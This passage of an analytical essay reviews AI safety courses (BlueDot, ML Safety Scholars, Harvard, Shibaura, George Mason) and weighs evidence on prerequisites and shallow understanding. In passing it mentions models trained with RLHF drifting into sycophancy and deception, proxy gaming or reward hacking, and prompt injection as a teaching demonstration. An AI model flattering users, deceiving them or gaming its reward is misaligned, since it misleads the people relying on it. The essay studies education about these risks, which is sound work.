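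The evidence that mixing students from different backgrounds helps them is weak. BlueDot published comments from participants in its March 2024 course, including a software engineer who was grateful for a group with backgrounds "from research engineering to journalism" and a machine learning engineer who especially enjoyed talking about technical governance. BlueDot chose these comments to promote the course, and they show that some participants enjoyed mixed groups, but not that those participants learned more.

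After the fellowships, AISST brings students from both back together through a shared membership, which they can apply for using separate technical and policy forms. It has around 95 members from across Harvard, including the law, business and public policy schools. AISST and MAIA also hold weekend retreats on research and policy every semester. But AISST has "a high bar for membership", so many students probably finish one fellowship without much contact with students in the other.

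### From one course to a sequence

Ngo's *Alignment 201 curriculum* was an early attempt at a harder course to follow the introduction. Readers spent five weeks on topics such as interpretability and ways to supervise AI on difficult tasks, then chose one of three two-week tracks: agent foundations, the science of deep learning, or eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model's answers to reflect the information it holds internally). They then spent two weeks on a literature review or project proposal.

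Ngo planned a small pilot of Alignment 201, followed by a course with discussions. BlueDot doesn't currently offer the course, and neither Ngo nor BlueDot seems to have published a reason. The entry requirements may have kept its audience small, since people who met them might have preferred to apply for a research programme.

BlueDot had a simpler sequence by early 2025. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* describes a five-day course for people who understood the basics of machine learning and refers everyone else to another short course, *Intro to Transformative AI*. The Fast-Track cost BlueDot roughly £600 per participant, and its final round was in February 2025.

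Later that year, BlueDot Impact announced courses on three levels. The first would be a two-hour starter course open to everyone. The second would have four parallel courses, on AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering", and the third would have advanced programmes on particular problems.

BlueDot said it created the new courses because OpenAI's o3 model had done far better on benchmarks than even experts expected, and its existing courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming. After interviewing more than 50 experts, it decided that society needs several independent layers of protection against dangerous AI, each with its own specialists, from treaty negotiators to interpretability researchers. The new courses therefore divide people mainly by the work they might do. None of BlueDot's stated reasons was that students had found the old course too easy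 or too hard, so the new courses don't show that it changed its mind about the 2024 complaints.

BlueDot Impact also had a practical reason to separate the projects from the teaching. In a proposal for modular courses, it suggested a standalone project phase, which would shorten the alignment and governance courses.

By 2026, the route for somebody interested in technical work looked like this:

| Course | Length | What BlueDot expects |
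|---|---|---|
| AI Foundations | 2 hours | Provides the background for Technical AI Safety |
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | Open to all backgrounds |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | Basics of how developers train language models; AGI Strategy strongly recommended |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 25 hours | Comfort with coding, or a written project instead; priority for Technical AI Safety graduates |

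A shared first course preserves some of the contact between technical and policy students that separate fellowships reduce. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is meant to help people choose between technical research, governance, biosecurity and building something new, so future engineers and officials can meet before they specialise.

The full route takes 82 hours, compared with about 48 for BlueDot's 2023 alignment course and its project. A longer route also gives people more points at which to stop. If 70% of people finish each of the three main courses and go on to the next, about 34% (0.7³) will finish all three. Some of the others will stop for good reasons, such as discovering in the first course that they would rather work on governance.

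The sequence hasn't removed the mismatch from the technical course. BlueDot still advertises it to machine learning researchers while accepting two hours of preparation as enough, so students' backgrounds may vary as widely as they did in 2024. Coding ability divides students sharply after the course. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants need professional coding experience or a few completed projects, and the mentors won't teach them to code. BlueDot's July 2026 overview doesn't list a programming course either, so a participant who can't code has to learn elsewhere or write an essay.

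### ML Safety Scholars

In summer 2022, the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a remote, nearly full-time course that taught the prerequisites as part of the programme. It was mostly for undergraduates, who needed to know how to program but didn't need any machine learning. They spent two weeks on general machine learning, three on deep learning and three on safety, followed by an optional project.

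For the first two weeks, students chose between a standard track, which used an MIT course and began with simple classifiers, and an advanced track, which used a PhD-level course from Carnegie Mellon and went straight to harder topics. *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* warned that the advanced track was "extremely fast paced" and might come with less help, and advised, "If in doubt, take the standard track." Everyone then studied the same deep learning material, so a student who chose the wrong track lost at most two weeks.

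In *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, the project manager, Woodside, reports that more than 450 people applied and the organisers admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Thirteen of the dropouts gave personal, family or health reasons, twelve wanted to spend their time on other things, and eight said the content was harder or took longer than they expected. Many students hadn't believed the programme would take 30–40 hours a week, but 47% of graduates reported spending more than 30.

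A demanding tier can lose students for reasons unrelated to ability. Some dropouts suggested a track with a lighter workload. The organisers had divided students by mathematical background, but free time seems to have mattered at least as much. Women were significantly more likely than men to drop out, and more women than men gave personal, family or health reasons.

Students also found the prerequisite deep learning section too fast and fell behind, so they spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. Woodside recommended cutting the general machine learning section, the only one with two tracks, and giving more time to deep learning and safety.

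Previous courses in machine learning or advanced mathematics didn't significantly predict grades among the graduates, and they didn't predict who dropped out. Perhaps the programme taught the prerequisites well enough to make up the difference. But differences would also have been harder to see because the sample was small, the organisers had already selected strong applicants, and students could resubmit work that failed. Programming, which the programme didn't teach, did cause trouble. Some students clearly lacked the necessary background, and Woodside wanted future applicants to prove they could write a fairly large amount of code.

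Teaching everything was expensive. Stipends were up to $4,500 each, so those for graduates alone could have totaled more than $280,000. Most graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without the money. Teaching assistants also held 16 office hours a week.

The Center's later courses did not teach the prerequisites. *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* describes an eight-week course that required a background in deep learning and had two tracks, an introductory one for people new to AI safety and an advanced one. The next version, described in *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, took at least five hours a week and paid participants $500.

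An Australian programme in 2025 taught the foundations more slowly. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a course held on 14 full Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne, which let people keep their jobs. It had an optional preparatory week, then three weeks on optimisation, neural networks and other basics. Participants programmed in pairs, with a different partner each week, and 19 out of 21 finished. The group was much smaller than the 2022 one, so the completion rates aren't directly comparable.

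### Who chooses the tier, and where it leads

Students know things about themselves that an application form won't show, but they may not know what a course will demand. A confident student can choose the advanced track and fall behind, while a capable but less confident one can choose the easier track and get bored.

Organisers who assign students to tiers depend on what the students tell them. In JMU's *Strategies for Creating Student Groups*, a university teacher describes students who worked out how a survey assigned people to groups, then lied on it to get into a "good group". They couldn't do what the other members expected, and their grades suffered. People have less reason to lie to get into the upper tier of a free reading group, unless they think it leads to research jobs.

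A short sample exercise would help students choose a tier. They learn more about whether they are ready by trying to work out one step of gradient descent, or fix ten lines of Python, than by reading a list of prerequisites. Some will still choose badly, so letting them switch after the first week also helps.

Students can get stuck after the lower tier when nothing suitable follows it. *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, a post for graduates of Ngo's introductory course, describes a gap between finishing the course and being able to contribute. The main programmes that could fill this gap had too few mentors, so many people would have to continue mostly alone, which the post ranks as by far the worst way to learn. It suggests that graduates could work through harder material in groups, even without a mentor.

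Rules about who can move up can also divide students. Students in CAIAC's *Advanced Technical Fellowship*, at Columbia, build neural networks from scratch and study interpretability. The fellowship is mainly for people who have recently finished the group's introductory technical fellowship. A student who began in the policy fellowship and later became interested in interpretability would probably have to take a second introductory course first.

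MAIA's bootcamp, which follows ARENA's curriculum, is more open. It requires only comfort with Python and introductory linear algebra, both of which students can learn outside the programme. A policy student who has spent a term learning them can apply without having taken any particular introductory course.

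## Whether shallow technical teaching misleads students about alignment research

A policy student who takes only one introductory course learns short descriptions of several technical methods. Some critics think this can be worse than learning nothing, because the student may mistake the descriptions for an understanding of alignment research.

Students may misunderstand how a method works. For example, they might believe that a chatbot trained with RLHF consults people's ratings whenever it answers, when the ratings were used only during training, to adjust its weights. Students may also have the wrong idea of what researchers do each day. Someone who has spent eight weeks discussing superintelligence may expect a job full of such discussions and end up fixing code. Students may also misjudge how settled the field's claims are, treating every method on the syllabus as a working solution,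 or a speculative argument about future AI as an established result.

More mathematics wouldn't correct all of these mistakes. A student who derives the RLHF objective learns how the method works, but not what it's like to spend three months on an experiment that fails, or whether RLHF will still work on systems far more capable than today's.

### The argument and who makes it

Spelled out, the argument that shallow courses mislead students has four premises:

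1. Shallow courses describe methods by their purpose and leave out the mechanism.
2. Students who learn methods this way can't tell when a method fails.
3. They feel that they understand the methods anyway.
4. They choose careers, propose projects or give advice on that basis.

People who teach AI safety usually make only part of this argument, and mostly in passing. After BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, one facilitator suggested that the techniques in the curriculum didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones reports the comment in a single sentence, without the facilitator's reasons. An engineer's review of the Center for AI Safety's machine learning course makes a similar complaint at much greater length, but that course had deep learning as a prerequisite.

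Both complaints are mainly about whether a course teaches the right things, not how deeply it teaches them. A student could know every formula behind a technique without knowing whether it addresses a fundamental problem. The case against shallow teaching therefore depends on evidence that people collected for other reasons.

### What BlueDot's students remembered about RLHF

BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in the June 2024 course, who had different levels of technical background, and asked them to explain RLHF about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave an accurate but vague account, in which a model trained on text from the internet answers prompts, people give feedback on the answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind that people rate highly. Few could explain in detail how the feedback enters training. Some mentioned the reward model, the reinforcement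 learning step or Elo scoring.

BlueDot seems to have taught how RLHF works, which doesn't fit the premise that shallow courses leave out the mechanism. Its ideal answer covered every step, including the penalty for changing the model too much. Participants had also seen a diagram of RLHF, and some thought back to it during the interview. Most seem to have forgotten the procedure or never taken it in.

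BlueDot's ideal answer wasn't quite right for every system either. It describes using many comparisons to give each answer an Elo score, which the reward model then learns to predict. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model directly on the comparisons, so a participant who mentioned Elo scoring may have remembered the lesson well and still been slightly wrong about InstructGPT. This hardly matters to most students, but it could lead some to think that every answer needs many comparisons, and so to overestimate the cost of human feedback.

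Participants could also describe how RLHF fails. They usually mentioned that people often choose answers that make them feel good, or that look right but are wrong, and that this can lead to sycophancy, deception or hallucination (confidently stating things that aren't true). This is only the first of the three levels of understanding RLHF, but it is enough to identify a major problem and its cause.

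A vague account of why models flatter users isn't enough to judge a proposed solution. Suppose a company says it has dealt with flattery by collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. If 88% of people prefer praise for a faulty proof to a patient correction, 100 comparisons measure that share to within about 6 percentage points, and 10,000 to within about 0.6. The extra data makes the reward model more accurate about a preference for flattery. To change the preference, the company would need different people or different instructions. A student who knows only the vague account could still think that more human feedback sounds like an improvement.

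The interviews have serious limits. BlueDot spoke only to people who had completed the learning phase, because those who dropped out didn't reply to its invitations. It published no counts, so the proportions behind "most" and "few" are unknown. It also had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether Harvard's students, for example, would explain RLHF much better eight weeks after studying it or would have forgotten the details too.

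### Whether students overrate their understanding

People often think they can explain how something works until they try. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

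The ratings fell, by 0.49 standard deviations in data from two of the original experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating before the exercise was higher than about 69% of the ratings after it. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. If AI safety students are similar, they will overrate their grasp of RLHF more than their knowledge of which laws apply to chatbots.

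One cause may be that people confuse what something is for with how it works, as critics of shallow courses expect. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Students who saw pictures of whole devices rated their understanding 5.37 out of 7 on average, and those who saw the devices with their parts exposed rated it 4.22. In a second experiment, without pictures, true-or-false questions about mechanisms led to lower ratings than questions about functions. A slide that shows the reward model and the penalty as separate parts might therefore leave students less confident that they understand the method than a sentence about learning from human preferences would, even if they don't understand the parts.

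But these results only partly apply to a course. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Failing to explain a zipper can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow, so the drop in ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence.

Students are also less familiar with reward models than with zippers. BlueDot's participants named the session on RLHF and constitutional AI (training a model with a written list of principles) as one of the two most challenging. They didn't want to feel dumb when they couldn't understand technical material, and they appreciated encouragement from facilitators and peers who admitted to struggling. People who feel dumb about a topic probably don't overestimate how well they understand it.

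*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports an experiment in which Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of an AI system's behaviour that were meant to be easy to understand. People felt they understood the system but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. This experiment supports the argument better than the zipper experiment does, because students need to make this kind of prediction to tell when a method will fail.

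None of these experiments compares people who have had an introduction to a topic with people who haven't. Two other sets of studies are more useful, but their results conflict. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants learned to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. They weren't overconfident at first, but became so after a few cases because they had formed elaborate theories from very little experience.

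*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (Withall, Mensink and Rapp, 2025) found no such surge. In the second experiment, 452 participants read either a 1,141-word introduction to natural selection or an unrelated text about comets, and then all took a 24-question test on natural selection.

| | Natural selection text | Comet text |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence about natural selection, out of 100 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
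| Average test score, out of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Overconfidence: confidence minus test score as a percentage | 16.6 | 13.7 |

Readers of the introduction became more confident, but they also knew more. Both groups were overconfident, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance, though the margin of error also allows for a real increase of up to about eight points.

The two studies may disagree because the zombie doctors had to work out the rules themselves, whereas Withall's participants read a careful summary of what biologists know. An introductory course can contain both situations, since a lecture on reward models is more like the biology text, while a student who builds a theory of alignment from three blog posts is more like the zombie doctors.

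Greater technical depth doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with more education generally judged their own understanding accurately but overrated their ability to explain topics in the field they had studied. An engineer who meets every prerequisite may still overestimate how well they can explain RLHF.

Teachers can reduce students' overconfidence by telling them their test scores, but warning them doesn't seem to work. Withall and colleagues told some readers that most non-experts have a poor grasp of natural selection, and their confidence rose about as much as that of readers who saw no warning. In another experiment, everyone took a test before reading, and half then learned their own score and the average. Their overconfidence fell from about 15 points to 4, while the others' stayed near 18. Learning their scores gave them a better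 idea of how much they knew, though it didn't teach them any more biology.

A weekly quiz like the one in Stanford's CS 120 could do the same for AI safety students. BlueDot added comprehension exercises in June 2024, but participants marked their own, which helps less if they can't recognise a wrong answer.

Some of the people BlueDot Impact interviewed said that having to discuss the material made them realise they didn't understand it as well as they had thought, which they found useful and motivating. This supports the premise that students overrate their understanding, but it also means the course corrected some of that overconfidence. Explaining a topic to a partner tests understanding much as writing down how a zipper works does, except that the partner can ask questions. Some participants found working in pairs less helpful for very technical topics, because neither person might know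 the right answer.

### How certain the field's claims sound

Simple explanations can also make a claim sound more certain than it is. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people short animated videos about scientific studies, some in plain language and others in the language of a scientific abstract. People who saw the plain versions found the studies more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate them. A separate video designed to reduce this bias made no difference.

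*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments about medical questions, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Readers of the easier version agreed with the claims more, were more confident in their own judgement, and were less keen to consult an expert.

This result is probably the most worrying one for anyone who teaches future advisers. A legislative aide who sees no need to call a researcher won't find out what the simple version omitted. But Salzmann and colleagues found no difference in what viewers intended to do afterwards, including looking for more information. Greater trust is also harmless when a claim deserves it, as the claim that RLHF makes chatbots more helpful does. The claim that RLHF will keep systems much cleverer than their supervisors under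 control doesn't yet deserve that trust.

A teacher can't solve this just by calling everything uncertain. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* reports that the better lay readers understood that findings were tentative, the more they doubted the text's scientific credibility. Students who hear that every result in alignment is provisional might conclude that researchers know nothing. A teacher would help them more by explaining which claims rest on repeated experiments, which on one paper, and which on argument alone.

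Students also judge their own understanding partly by what they hear about experts. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, people rated their own understanding of some scientific information 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood it, and 2.70 when told that scientists didn't. So an instructor who admits that researchers can't yet explain why a technique works may make students more realistic about their own understanding.

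Students with technical training can also take claims on trust. In a Harvard class that required students to pass a programming test to get in, one student complained that the class accepted industry work without question.

### Careers, projects and advice

There is little evidence about what students do with a shallow understanding. Some of BlueDot's participants wanted to move into AI safety, some wanted to talk about it better, and others were curious. Nobody seems to have tracked them to see whether a misunderstanding led to a bad decision. Those who try to become researchers will probably discover the gaps in their understanding quickly, since programmes like ARENA test applicants' coding.

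Participants seem to have been unsure what work in the field involves. Their projects could be explainers, theoretical research or policy proposals, but they worried about how technical the projects had to be, and one was afraid that only machine learning engineering would count. Jones also says participants commonly misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should be motivated to work on.

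The projects gave participants a little experience of research. Several participants and a facilitator thought 20 hours was too short for anything substantial, and that a beginner would need longer for several of BlueDot's own example projects. Participants often got stuck on implementation, which may have been a more realistic introduction to a research job than anything in the readings. But they couldn't learn from a 20-hour project what happens when an idea fails and somebody has to decide whether to keep going.

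Half the participants submitted a project, and judges rated 56% of the submissions high-quality. Jones used the projects to assess participants' research taste, or their ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. They did better than participants in the previous round, but Jones thought most had improved only from "poor" to "okay".

This is one organiser's subjective judgement, and it is weak evidence about the half who submitted nothing. Jones gives a good deal of credit to a new template for project proposals, which may have improved the proposals more than it improved the writers' judgement. Still, an organiser has little reason to understate what students learned, so the modest verdict is fairly believable. It suggests that people shouldn't choose a research direction based on one introductory course.

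But more mathematics might not have improved anyone's research taste. Jones relates research taste to critical thinking and to having a clear reason for working on AI safety, which helps people ask whether an idea would solve the problem they care about. A student can implement RLHF correctly without having to decide whether an experiment is worth doing.

Advisers are a different case, because their job may never test their technical knowledge. Defenders of open courses can reply that a vague but correct account is often enough for policy work, since an adviser who has learned it knows to ask who did the rating and whether the company checked for flattery. One policy analyst who found the course very helpful told BlueDot that most science policy moves slowly enough to manage without help, but AI moves fast and many people publish misinformation about it.

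Without a shallow course, an adviser like this would usually take no course at all. The course does harm only if it leaves the adviser worse off than relying on news reports and company statements would, and nothing in BlueDot's interviews suggests that it did. The danger is greatest when advisers go beyond asking questions and recommend technical solutions, such as requiring every company to collect more human feedback.

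An exercise from research on the illusion of explanatory depth could help students notice what they don't understand. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people rated their understanding of political policies, then either listed reasons for a policy or explained how it would work. Only explaining significantly lowered their ratings. A policy student could be confident about a rule requiring companies to test models for flattery until asked who writes the test, what score counts as a failure, and what happens to a model that fails. The student could discover these gaps without knowing any calculus.

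### How technical courses can mislead

Technical courses tend to favour topics that students can program in a few weeks, so students may think these are the important ones. Student feedback can strengthen this tendency. Some of BlueDot's interviewees suggested replacing theoretical content with empirical work such as interpretability, which they found most engaging, and only one suggested adding theory. Following the majority would make a course more popular, but engagement doesn't show which problems matter most.

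Students can also lose sight of how a technique relates to the risks. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* reviews the Center for AI Safety's course about a month after its release. The reviewer, an oil and gas engineer who had never worked in machine learning, liked the course's systematic approach but struggled to connect many parts to the sections they were in, or to safety at all. The reviewer asked readers to treat the criticisms as examples of how a participant might misinterpret the course. Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, added replies to the text.

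Some of the criticisms were based on technical mistakes. The course covers adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to fool with small changes to their inputs. The reviewer thought that making an image classifier robust was basically the same as making it more capable. Woodside replied that robust models tend to be less accurate.

A made-up example shows how a robust model can be less accurate than an ordinary one. Suppose each picture contains one obvious clue to what it shows, which is right 90% of the time, and hundreds of faint clues that together are right 99% of the time. An ordinary model uses the faint clues and gets 99% of pictures right. But an attacker can change the faint clues without anyone noticing, so a robust model uses only the obvious clue and gets 90% right.

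The reviewer had studied by watching the videos and browsing the review questions, which makes a technical course fairly shallow. A student who had trained both kinds of model would have seen the difference, so this mistake supports the case for practical work.

Other criticisms had nothing to do with technical depth. The reviewer couldn't see what cyberdefence had to do with making AI systems safe. Woodside pointed out that a responsible developer's model is still dangerous if someone steals it and uses it irresponsibly. The reviewer also wondered why anyone would need to detect proxy gaming (much the same as reward hacking) when the model is only doing what it was told. Woodside answered that asking a large group of people what they think is slow and using a reward model is quick, so automatically detecting when the two diverge would help a lot. Both answers could have gone into a lecture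 without any mathematics.

The reviewer also doubted that training a classifier on rotated pictures would help to align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought such techniques could give some insight into what general robustness requires. A student who does the exercise without learning about this limitation could easily overestimate how much of the problem it solves.

The reviewer was also disappointed by the chapter on existential risk, which relied on fairly superficial arguments and the opinions of famous people. The reviewer wanted to know, step by step, how today's systems might lead to a catastrophe and how the techniques in the course would prevent it. Woodside replied that the chapter wasn't finished. A commenter on the review defended the light treatment of existential risk, arguing much as the course's announcement had that too much material on the subject might put off people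 interested only in the technical content. The reviewer thought it might be better to remove the chapter than to leave its arguments incomplete.

The reviewer also thought the course didn't directly tackle the "hard problem" of alignment, though it might give others more time to solve it. According to Woodside, the course's creators believed there were many hard problems rather than one, and that researchers would have to work on them step by step. The BlueDot facilitator's comment about fundamental problems raises the same question. Researchers still disagree about it, so an instructor who presents either view as settled misleads students, however much mathematics the course contains.

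## What course evaluations show about prerequisites

Teachers who argue about prerequisites rarely have data on who learned what, but a few courses have published evaluations. Three of these courses took very different approaches. Harvard's *CS 2881R* required a lot of preparation. A seven-week course at Japan's Shibaura Institute of Technology had no programming. UNIV 182, a general AI course rather than an AI safety course, at George Mason University in Virginia, taught students to build AI systems without requiring any background.

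### Strict requirements at Harvard

Of 65 students, 44 responded to Harvard's official evaluation, though not all answered every question. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department's courses.

Students didn't find the course very hard, despite its long list of prerequisites. They rated its difficulty 2.78 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Of the 32 who answered the question, 17 called the course moderate, ten called it easy or very easy, and five called it difficult. Students reported working an average of 5.47 hours a week outside class, not counting anyone who answered 31 hours or more.

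Fifteen students described the background they thought was necessary. Their answers suggest that the course did not use much of what Harvard required, although the students may instead have been so well prepared that hard material felt easy. Eight mentioned knowledge or experience of AI or machine learning, six mentioned doing research or reading papers, and four mentioned programming by name. Only one mentioned mathematical ability, which they thought students needed to truly understand the readings. One student answered "Anything?" and added that the course "doesn't use any real math". Elsewhere in the evaluation, a computer science senior wrote that some Python was enough, partly because the course encouraged students to use AI tools.

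But people easily forget what they rely on. A student who learned logarithms years ago can read a formula for KL divergence without noticing that it requires preparation. These students had also replicated an experiment as part of their application, so they could only guess how someone without their background would have coped.

How much mathematics students needed also depended on how closely they read. One student described many of the readings as deeply technical but said students could skim them. Another complained that more than 150 pages of reading made people start skimming early. Skimming a paper takes much less mathematics than checking its derivations, so the difficulty rating may partly reflect how little of the mathematics students attempted.

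When Harvard asked students how to improve its first AI safety course, four wanted more technical content, such as interpretability techniques, problem sets, or a longer version of the technical material from the second week. Another had enjoyed Homework Zero and was surprised that the class was mostly reading after that. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that some of the 21 students (out of 69) who answered a separate survey also wanted more technical lectures. One student, however, listed "very technical" among the course's strengths.

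Harvard could close the gap between its requirements and its teaching by requiring less or by teaching more mathematics. The comments favour teaching more, but they come only from people who were admitted. People put off by the prerequisites might have preferred lower requirements.

The requirements didn't produce a uniform class either. One student thought participants' very different backgrounds made the course worse by making it harder to form project groups that worked well together.

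The student who complained that the course took industry work "as gospel" wanted far more whole-class discussion and thought that posting recordings on YouTube discouraged controversy. This was probably a minority view, since 27 of 29 respondents felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. But respondents to the second survey also showed a fairly strong desire for more time to challenge guest speakers.

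### Seven weeks without coding at Shibaura

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate course that met on seven Wednesday mornings in 2024, for 3.5 hours each. The first two weeks covered machine learning, including overfitting (when a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern) and several kinds of neural network. In the third week, a guest explained how to build a transformer, but students didn't build one. The rest of the course was mostly about alignment.

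The 35 students worked in groups of five or six. For the midterm, each group chose a failure, such as hallucination or a badly specified reward, and presented a way to test for it and one or two remedies. The final project was a more detailed plan of the same kind, with a written report. Students could therefore pass with a well-reasoned plan, without running the experiments in it.

Most of Shibaura's students were taking master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering, although exchange undergraduates could join and a minority knew very little machine learning when they started. The results therefore mainly show how a course without coding works for students used to technical subjects. An open course for philosophers would have a different audience.

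Nineteen students answered an anonymous survey at the end of the course about whether they had learned the basics of machine learning, the range of its applications, and how to reason about ethics and safety. For each goal, 16 students (84.2%) said they had achieved it at least "somewhat", and two (10.5%) chose "not at all achieved". Overall, 84.2% were satisfied with the course.

Tan and colleagues think the similar results for machine learning and safety reasoning show that teaching the two together helped. That's possible, but the results could also be similar because students who like a course may give high marks to everything in it. Nearly half the class, 16 students, didn't answer, so the share of the whole class who felt they had learned the basics could be anywhere from 46% to 91%.

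Two students chose "not at all achieved". Tan and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low scores: some students had little background in machine learning, the compressed schedule made it hard to catch up after missing a session, and some had expected to write code. The survey results don't show which of these applied to the two students. If the survey had asked about previous courses, the instructors could have checked whether both were beginners, although two people would still be too few to support a firm conclusion about prerequisites.

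Several students wanted the course to be more technical, and one asked for "actual coding". But Tan and colleagues found that short demonstrations could meet many of these requests without full programming labs. For example, an instructor could show a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a chatbot reads. For the next run, the instructors planned demonstrations of five to eight minutes. They also planned a preparatory unit of two or three short videos with a quiz, to help students with weaker backgrounds in the first two weeks.

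Students asked for more technical work at both Harvard, which required programming, and Shibaura, which avoided it. Such requests are therefore a poor guide to whether a course has the right prerequisites. They may mostly show that people who choose these courses enjoy hands-on work.

One Shibaura group turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. This shows that a course without coding can lead to research, but Tan and colleagues don't report what the group knew when it started.

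### Building AI systems without prerequisites

UNIV 182 is a better test of what beginners can do, because more than 80% of its students came from outside STEM and most had never written code. Amarda Shehu, a computer scientist and George Mason's chief AI officer, designed and taught the course. In autumn 2025, students studied neural networks from the single artificial neuron to the transformer.

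Students first trained an image classifier with a graphical tool. They then moved to notebooks of prepared code, where they changed settings, ran the program and interpreted the results. In one individual assignment, they trained a network on images and made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer. They also made controlled changes and observed the effects. This work involves much less programming than replicating a paper, but it is still experimental.

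According to *From Understanding to Creation*, 33 of the 38 students passed. The five who failed had each submitted between one and five of the eight pieces of assessed work, and everyone who submitted all eight passed. About 92% submitted the saliency assignment, slightly more than submitted the first homework, which was non-technical. So the technical work doesn't seem to have driven away students who had already enrolled.

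Shehu classified students' work at four points in the course to see whether their reasoning improved. She used Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills in the order remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. In the first homework, 90% of the reasoning was at the level of applying or below. In the final project, 95% was at the level of analysing or above.

This looks like a dramatic improvement, but the scoring rules produce part of it. For each piece of work, Shehu decided in advance which kind of reasoning counted as which level, and the lowest category changed:

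| Piece of work | Weakest category | Level it received |
|---|---|---|
| First homework | Simple description or general ethical concern | Remember or understand |
| First debate | General concern about society | Apply |
| Third homework | None of the three skills Shehu looked for | Apply |
| Final project | Surface-level versions of the design skills | Analyse |

A student who expressed the same general worry about bias in the homework and in the debate would have moved up a level without learning anything. By the final project, even surface-level work counted as analysis, so a figure close to 95% was almost guaranteed. The reported levels also don't always follow from the rules. Only technically specific arguments counted as evaluation, and they made up 3% of arguments in the first debate, but the paper reports 12% at the evaluation level.

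Comparing individuals with teams causes another problem. In the first homework, 10% of submissions traced a technical choice, such as what data to collect, through to an ethical consequence. In the final project, four of the six teams did this in specific terms. But a team may need only one member who can do it. If one student in ten had this skill and nobody learned anything, a random team of five would include such a student with probability

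1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Two or three of the six teams would then have one, and four or more would about a fifth of the time. The teams also revised their projects after two rounds of feedback from Shehu. This comparison is weak evidence that they learned a great deal, although they may well have.

The third homework is more convincing because students did it alone. They used generative AI to make something, such as a poem or a game, and then evaluated the result. Without being told to, 55% tested the AI systematically, for example by changing one part of a prompt at a time. And 70% distinguished between output that sounded good and output that was correct or original. Many students seem to have applied what they learned in the midterm to a new task. In the midterm, teams had tested chatbots and scored their answers and explanations separately.

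However, even after lectures on transformers, most students still couldn't connect the faults they found to loss functions, training objectives or the inner workings of a transformer. This suggests that beginners can learn to test a model carefully within a semester but need more time or preparation to understand why it fails. For many future policy advisers, knowing how to test a model may be enough.

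In the university's survey, students rated their understanding of the main concepts an average of 4.42 out of 5. The paper doesn't report how many students responded, but its averages and standard deviations are consistent with about 12 responses. Shehu also acknowledges that students who completed the course may have been unusually motivated or comfortable with technical work, so the results can't be attributed entirely to the course's design.

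### Difficult readings and missing comparisons

A course designed for beginners can still be too hard for them. In 2023, the University of Texas offered a one-credit introduction to AI to students, staff and the public, and 788 people signed up. The organisers asked lecturers to assume no technical knowledge, but the lecturers also chose the readings. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* reports that 51% of respondents found the readings difficult, compared with 30% for the lectures. One participant found some of the reading mathematically challenging and suggested adding prerequisites.

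Prerequisites would have solved this problem by excluding most of the people the course was for. Choosing easier readings was less drastic, and the organisers thought popular news articles might help. When students complain about difficulty, a teacher should first check whether the course needs the hard part.

Some open courses test what students know. *Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Life 2.0* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2024) describes a course at the University of Trento for students of law, sociology, economics, computer science and other subjects. Twenty-four of the 29 students who registered finished the course, and they averaged 80.6 out of 100 on the final quiz. Four of the five who dropped out said they had been too busy.

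The quiz had ten multiple-choice questions and five open ones, so it measured learning more directly than a satisfaction survey. But Kasinidou and colleagues don't report computer scientists' scores separately. Only four of the students who finished were computer scientists, so even a large gap might have been due to chance. Students also took no equivalent test at the start, and some may already have known many of the answers.

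### Whether earlier coursework predicts results

Research on ordinary machine learning courses gives a more direct answer, although these courses aren't about safety. *Prerequisites and Performance in a Machine Learning Course* examines an upper-year course at two sites. The researchers used linear models, which predict a student's mark by adding up weighted scores:

predicted mark = constant + b₁ × calculus grade + b₂ × linear algebra grade + …

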